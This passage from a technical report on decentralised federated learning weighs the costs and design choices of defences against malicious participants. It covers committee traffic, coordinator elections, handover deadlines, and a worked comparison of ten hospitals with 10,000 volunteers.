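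Committees mainly add messages. In BFLC's attack tests, every update had to reach 18 committee members instead of one server. Compression can reduce this traffic. Argyrou and colleagues shrank each update from 1,283 to 128 kilobytes, which lowered balanced accuracy from 98.35% to 97.54% in tests without attackers. Compression took at most 17 milliseconds per round. Handovers then account for most of the traffic, because the uncompressed model and records are more than 20 times the size of the five compressed updates.

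The amount of computing a defence uses depends partly on how many participants stop training to check others. In BFLC's tests, a fifth of the nodes did this. FedReview used as many reviewers as trainers, but most of its clients would otherwise have been idle in a given round.

Slow convergence is easy to confuse with a lasting loss of accuracy. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* avoided this by training on the heart disease data until accuracy levelled off, which took 106 rounds instead of the benchmark's usual 15. The losses it reports are therefore unlikely to disappear with more training. A defence's benefit can also take time to appear. In Jiang and colleagues' system, voting began in round 100, but the gain in accuracy appeared only after about round 150.

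Waiting becomes a bigger problem as groups grow. If each participant has a 5% chance of being late, a group of ten waits for someone in 40% of rounds and a group of 100 in more than 99%. A system that stops waiting saves time but loses the late updates, which tend to come from the same slow devices.

### What participants must agree on before roles change

Participants can change roles safely only if they agree on who the members are, who won the draw, which model is current and what each member's record contains. Disagreement about any of these can split the training run.

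Suppose ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, choose a coordinator by adding up random numbers, dividing the sum by the number of nodes and using the remainder to pick a node from their list. The sum is 47, and node 3 has just lost its connection. Nodes that haven't noticed divide by ten and choose node 7. Nodes that have already removed node 3 from their list divide by nine and choose node 2. Two coordinators now collect updates and publish different models.

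The nodes can prevent this by signing each change to the list before it takes effect. If at most three of the ten are malicious, seven signatures are enough. Any two groups of seven share at least four nodes, so at least one honest node belongs to both, and it will sign only one version. But if the three malicious nodes stay silent, all seven honest nodes have to sign, so a single lost connection would block the change.

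Participants also need the same version of the model. If a node misses a round and trains on an old version, its update won't match the result a checker gets by repeating the calculation on the current one. The check shows that the work is out of date, but not whether the node is malicious or slow.

Under an attendance rule like that of Argyrou and colleagues, nodes may choose different successors for a role if some count a late reply as an absence and others do not. The group therefore has to agree on a deadline and on who decides whether a reply met it.

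A deadline can't distinguish slow honest coordinators from malicious ones. Suppose a normal round takes 40 seconds, ten nodes take turns coordinating, and the group replaces a coordinator that hasn't finished after 120 seconds. One malicious node that always finishes after 119 seconds makes training about 20% longer. A 60-second limit would reduce the delay to about 5%, but would also exclude honest coordinators whose connections add more than 20 seconds.

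Existing software makes role changes harder. According to Wang and Zhao, most common federated learning frameworks do not allow the machine that combines the updates to change during training. Argyrou and colleagues used one of these frameworks, Flower, with a new server process for each round. Wang and Zhao add that separate institutions may not allow direct connections between their machines, which would prevent the coordinator from sending its records directly to its successor.

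### Ten hospitals and ten thousand volunteers

Wang and Zhao distinguish collaborations that the partners arrange in advance from open ones that recruit strangers with incentives. They treat partners in the first kind as trustworthy, but a known hospital can still have a compromised computer or send poisoned updates. Suppose ten hospitals, two of them malicious, and 10,000 volunteers, a tenth of them malicious, each train a model with ten million parameters for 500 rounds. The following choices would suit them:

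| Choice | Ten hospitals | 10,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample per round | All ten | A few hundred |
| Term of a coordinator or committee | About 20 rounds, with checks every round | One round |
| Memory of conduct | The whole run | Short, or none for individuals |
| Response to suspicion | Investigation before removal | Automatic rejection or a lower weight |

All ten hospitals should take part in every round, so that the two malicious ones can never form a majority. If the server drew only three hospitals at a time, both malicious ones would be in the sample, and outnumber the honest one, in 6.7% of rounds. Even with all ten present, the number of hospitals limits the choice of rule. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* lists minimum group sizes of 2f + 3 for Krum and 4f + 3 for Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with trimming, where f is the number of attackers. Ten hospitals are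 enough for Krum with up to three attackers, but Bulyan can tolerate only one.

The volunteers can't all send updates every round. If a tenth of them are malicious, only 369 volunteers, less than 4% of the network, are needed to achieve the best order of error under FedRo's formula. If each has a 5% chance of failing to respond, all 369 will almost never reply in the same round. The server should therefore invite about 390 and combine the updates that arrive by a fixed deadline. Taking the first 369 replies would favour fast devices and attackers that are always online.

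Long memory is much more useful for the hospitals than for the volunteers. Suppose an attacker adds 0.3σ to each report. After 500 rounds, a malicious hospital's running total is 6.7 standard deviations from the honest average. A volunteer takes part only about 18 times, so a malicious volunteer's total is off by 1.3 standard deviations, which many honest volunteers would exceed by chance. Storing two running sums per participant would take 0.8 gigabytes for the hospitals and 800 gigabytes for the volunteers. Volunteers who can re-register freely could also discard their records at any time.

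However, an honest hospital with unusual patients could build up the same 6.7 standard deviations. Ten known partners can examine a suspicious hospital's data and equipment before they decide, and the Cleveland result shows why they should. A network of strangers cannot practically investigate each case, so it should use milder penalties, so that a false alarm does not permanently penalise an honest participant.

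Term length depends on how much data each handover must transfer. The hospitals' model and running sums come to 0.84 gigabytes. Passing them on after every round would transfer about 420 gigabytes over the run, compared with 21 gigabytes for terms of 20 rounds. Since a malicious coordinator could ruin the model in a single round, the other hospitals must recompute each result and be able to end a term early. The volunteers' committees have no long records to pass on, so replacing them every round adds little overhead. It also gives an attacker less time to take over the members' machines, which matters more in a network where nobody knows who runs those machines.
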